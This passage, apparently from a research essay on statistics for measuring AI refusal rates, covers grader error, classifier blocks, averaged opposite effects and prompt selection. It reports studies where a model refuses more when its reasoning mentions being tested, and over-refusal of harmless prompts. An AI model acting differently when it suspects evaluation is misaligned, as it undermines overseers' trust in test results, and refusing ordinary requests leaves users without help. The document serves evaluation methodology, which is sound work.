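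Zhuang and Aranguri decline to report the comparison as a finding because removing the sentence affects which continuations later mention testing, so those that don't mention it are no longer comparable between arms. Comparing all 14,240 continuations in each arm avoids this problem and gives refusal rates of 45.5% with the sentence and 45.7% without it. But about 61% of the continuations without the sentence still mentioned testing, so this comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if the model never considered that it was being tested.

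### Errors by the grader

Most of these studies use another language model to decide whether a response is a refusal. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it labels correctly. If the true refusal rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

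observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity shrinks every difference to 79% of its true size, which biases the results towards "no effect". If the data give an upper bound of 0.40 pp on the observed rise, the bound on the true rise is 0.40/0.79, or about 0.51 pp. A developer would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 pp but fail after correcting for the grader.

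When refusals are rare, even a specificity of 99% is a problem. Suppose this grader produced the counts of 60 and 79 refusals, each in 5,000 conversations. About 50 of the first 60 would be ordinary answers mislabelled as refusals. The true refusal rate would have nearly tripled, from about 0.25% to 0.73%, while the recorded rate rose by less than a third.

Developers can estimate a grader's accuracy by comparing its labels with a person's, but small comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. Jordan labelled 100 responses by hand and used two grading models, neither made by the company whose model was being tested. In the 89 cases where the two graders agreed, the published figures imply that they correctly labelled 59 of 60 refusals but mislabelled 7 of 29 responses that complied. Their specificity was therefore 76%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 88%. Jordan deliberately chose difficult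 responses, so the graders are probably more accurate on typical ones. Zhuang and Aranguri checked the labels for awareness of testing by hand but not those for refusal, so nobody can use their checks to correct the 0.77 points for grading errors.

Grading errors that differ between arms are worse, because they can hide a change completely or create a false one. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline more gently, and the grader then detects 60% of refusals instead of 80% because it misses some of the new wording. If the true refusal rate rises from 10% to 13% and the grader makes no other errors, the recorded rate falls from 8.0% to 7.8%. Testing more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

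Searches for stock phrases are especially vulnerable to changes in wording. In Jordan's data, such a search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the graders' 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the search put the rate at 7.0%, compared with the graders' 11.5%.

In Jordan's results for Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier refused request changed the model's compliance by −2.2 points, with a confidence interval from −6.0 to +1.7. That interval covers only sampling error, so it is weaker evidence of a small effect than it looks. The two graders disagreed about 20% to 28.5% of the responses, depending on the condition. If the disputed responses could fall either way, the change could be anywhere from −27.2 to +18.0 points, though neither extreme is likely.

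A developer can check whether the grader's error rate differs between arms by having people label random responses from both without knowing which arm each came from. This takes many labels when refusals are rare. If the grader wrongly labels 1.0% of ordinary answers as refusals in one arm and 0.6% in the other, people would have to label about 7,800 answers from each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking only the responses that seem to have changed takes fewer labels. Kadadekar did this in the batching study and confirmed only 17 of 63 flips, but this method can't find changes that the grader missed.

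### Blocked by a classifier or refused by the model

A refusal can come from a classifier that stops the request, from the model itself, or from a filter that removes the model's answer afterwards. Jordan recorded these separately for 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a classifier stopped another 794 prompts before or during the response. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, classifiers blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused a further 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would see on that set came from classifiers.

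An evaluator who counts only written refusals can easily miss a safeguard's effect. In Sharma and colleagues' chemistry test, Claude refused 3.6% of queries and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. An evaluator who graded only Claude's own answers would have found no change, although users saw almost twice as many refusals.

Some evaluation software may treat a blocked request as a technical error and drop it, which would shrink the sample and could make a system look less safe than it is. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Opus 5 itself refused 59.7% of prompts and classifiers blocked another 34.6%, so the system stopped 94.3% in total.

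Counting only blocks is just as misleading. Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2, but that figure doesn't show how many of the requests the classifiers now let through are refused by the model itself. A developer making a claim about users' experience should report the total refusal rate, along with separate rates for the classifiers and the model.

### Averages of opposite changes

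Pooling harmful and harmless requests, or averaging over topics, can hide opposite changes. If 5% of conversations concern chemistry and a new classifier raises their refusal rate by 3.4 percentage points, a fall of 0.18 points in all other conversations would leave the overall rate unchanged.

In Jordan's experiment, the effects were much larger and went in opposite directions for different models. An earlier refused request raised compliance with a smaller version of it by 36.5 points for Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compliance rose by an average of only 4.6 points across all nine models, and hardly any of them had a change close to that average.

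Rises and falls in compliance on different requests can also partly cancel out within one model. GPT-5 mini's compliance rose by 5.2 points on average, with an interval that included zero. But Jordan found that, after allowing for random variation between responses, the effect's standard deviation across requests was at least 24.6 points for every model except Gemini 3 Flash. If GPT-5 mini's effects followed a normal distribution, compliance would have fallen by more than 10 points on about a quarter of the requests and risen by more than 10 points on about two fifths. Jordan cautions that the variation may be overstated for GPT-5 mini because it sometimes repeats its answers word for word.

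A developer who finds no average change should therefore publish how the changes were spread across prompts, along with results for groups of requests chosen in advance. Choosing the groups afterwards makes it easy to find differences due to chance. Groups that depend on the intervention cause the same problem that Zhuang and Aranguri had.

### Test prompts and real conversations

A precise result on test prompts may not apply to real traffic. Most refusal tests send a single prompt with no earlier conversation. When Jordan's nine models first answered an ordinary factual question on the same topic, compliance with the test request that followed fell in every model, by 17.8 points on average. Opus 5's compliance dropped from 29.3% to 10.8%. All 60 requests asked for a critical opinion about institutions, and the effect disappeared on prompts from public refusal tests, so it doesn't hold for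 all conversations. But a developer who tests only opening messages can't assume that an intervention will have the same effect later in a conversation.

Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. On 52 harmful prompts, Qwen3-32B refused 63.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% when it didn't. Prompts that lead the model to mention a test may be ones it would refuse anyway, so Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences into the reasoning to check for a causal effect. The model refused 70.7% of the time after a sentence suggesting that the user was testing its ability to refuse, compared with 48.8% after one about its ability to follow complex instructions. If test prompts push refusals close to 100%, the test has little room to show a further increase.

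How developers select prompts can also distort a comparison. Jordan collected prompts that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For one group, the compliance rate was 42.3% in the responses used for selection but only 23.1% in fresh responses, although the models had not changed. This is regression to the mean. Prompts chosen partly because of chance results tend to give less extreme results when tested again. A developer who used the selection results as the baseline could introduce an intervention that raised compliance by 19 points and see no change. Jordan avoided this by measuring the baseline again.

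A random sample of real conversations, like the 5,000 that Sharma and colleagues used, avoids most of these problems but will contain few unusual requests. If 1% of conversations concern chemistry, there will be about 50 in the sample, and a rise of 3.4 percentage points would add fewer than two refusals. To claim that a safeguard left chemistry students unaffected, a developer would need to sample many more conversations about chemistry.
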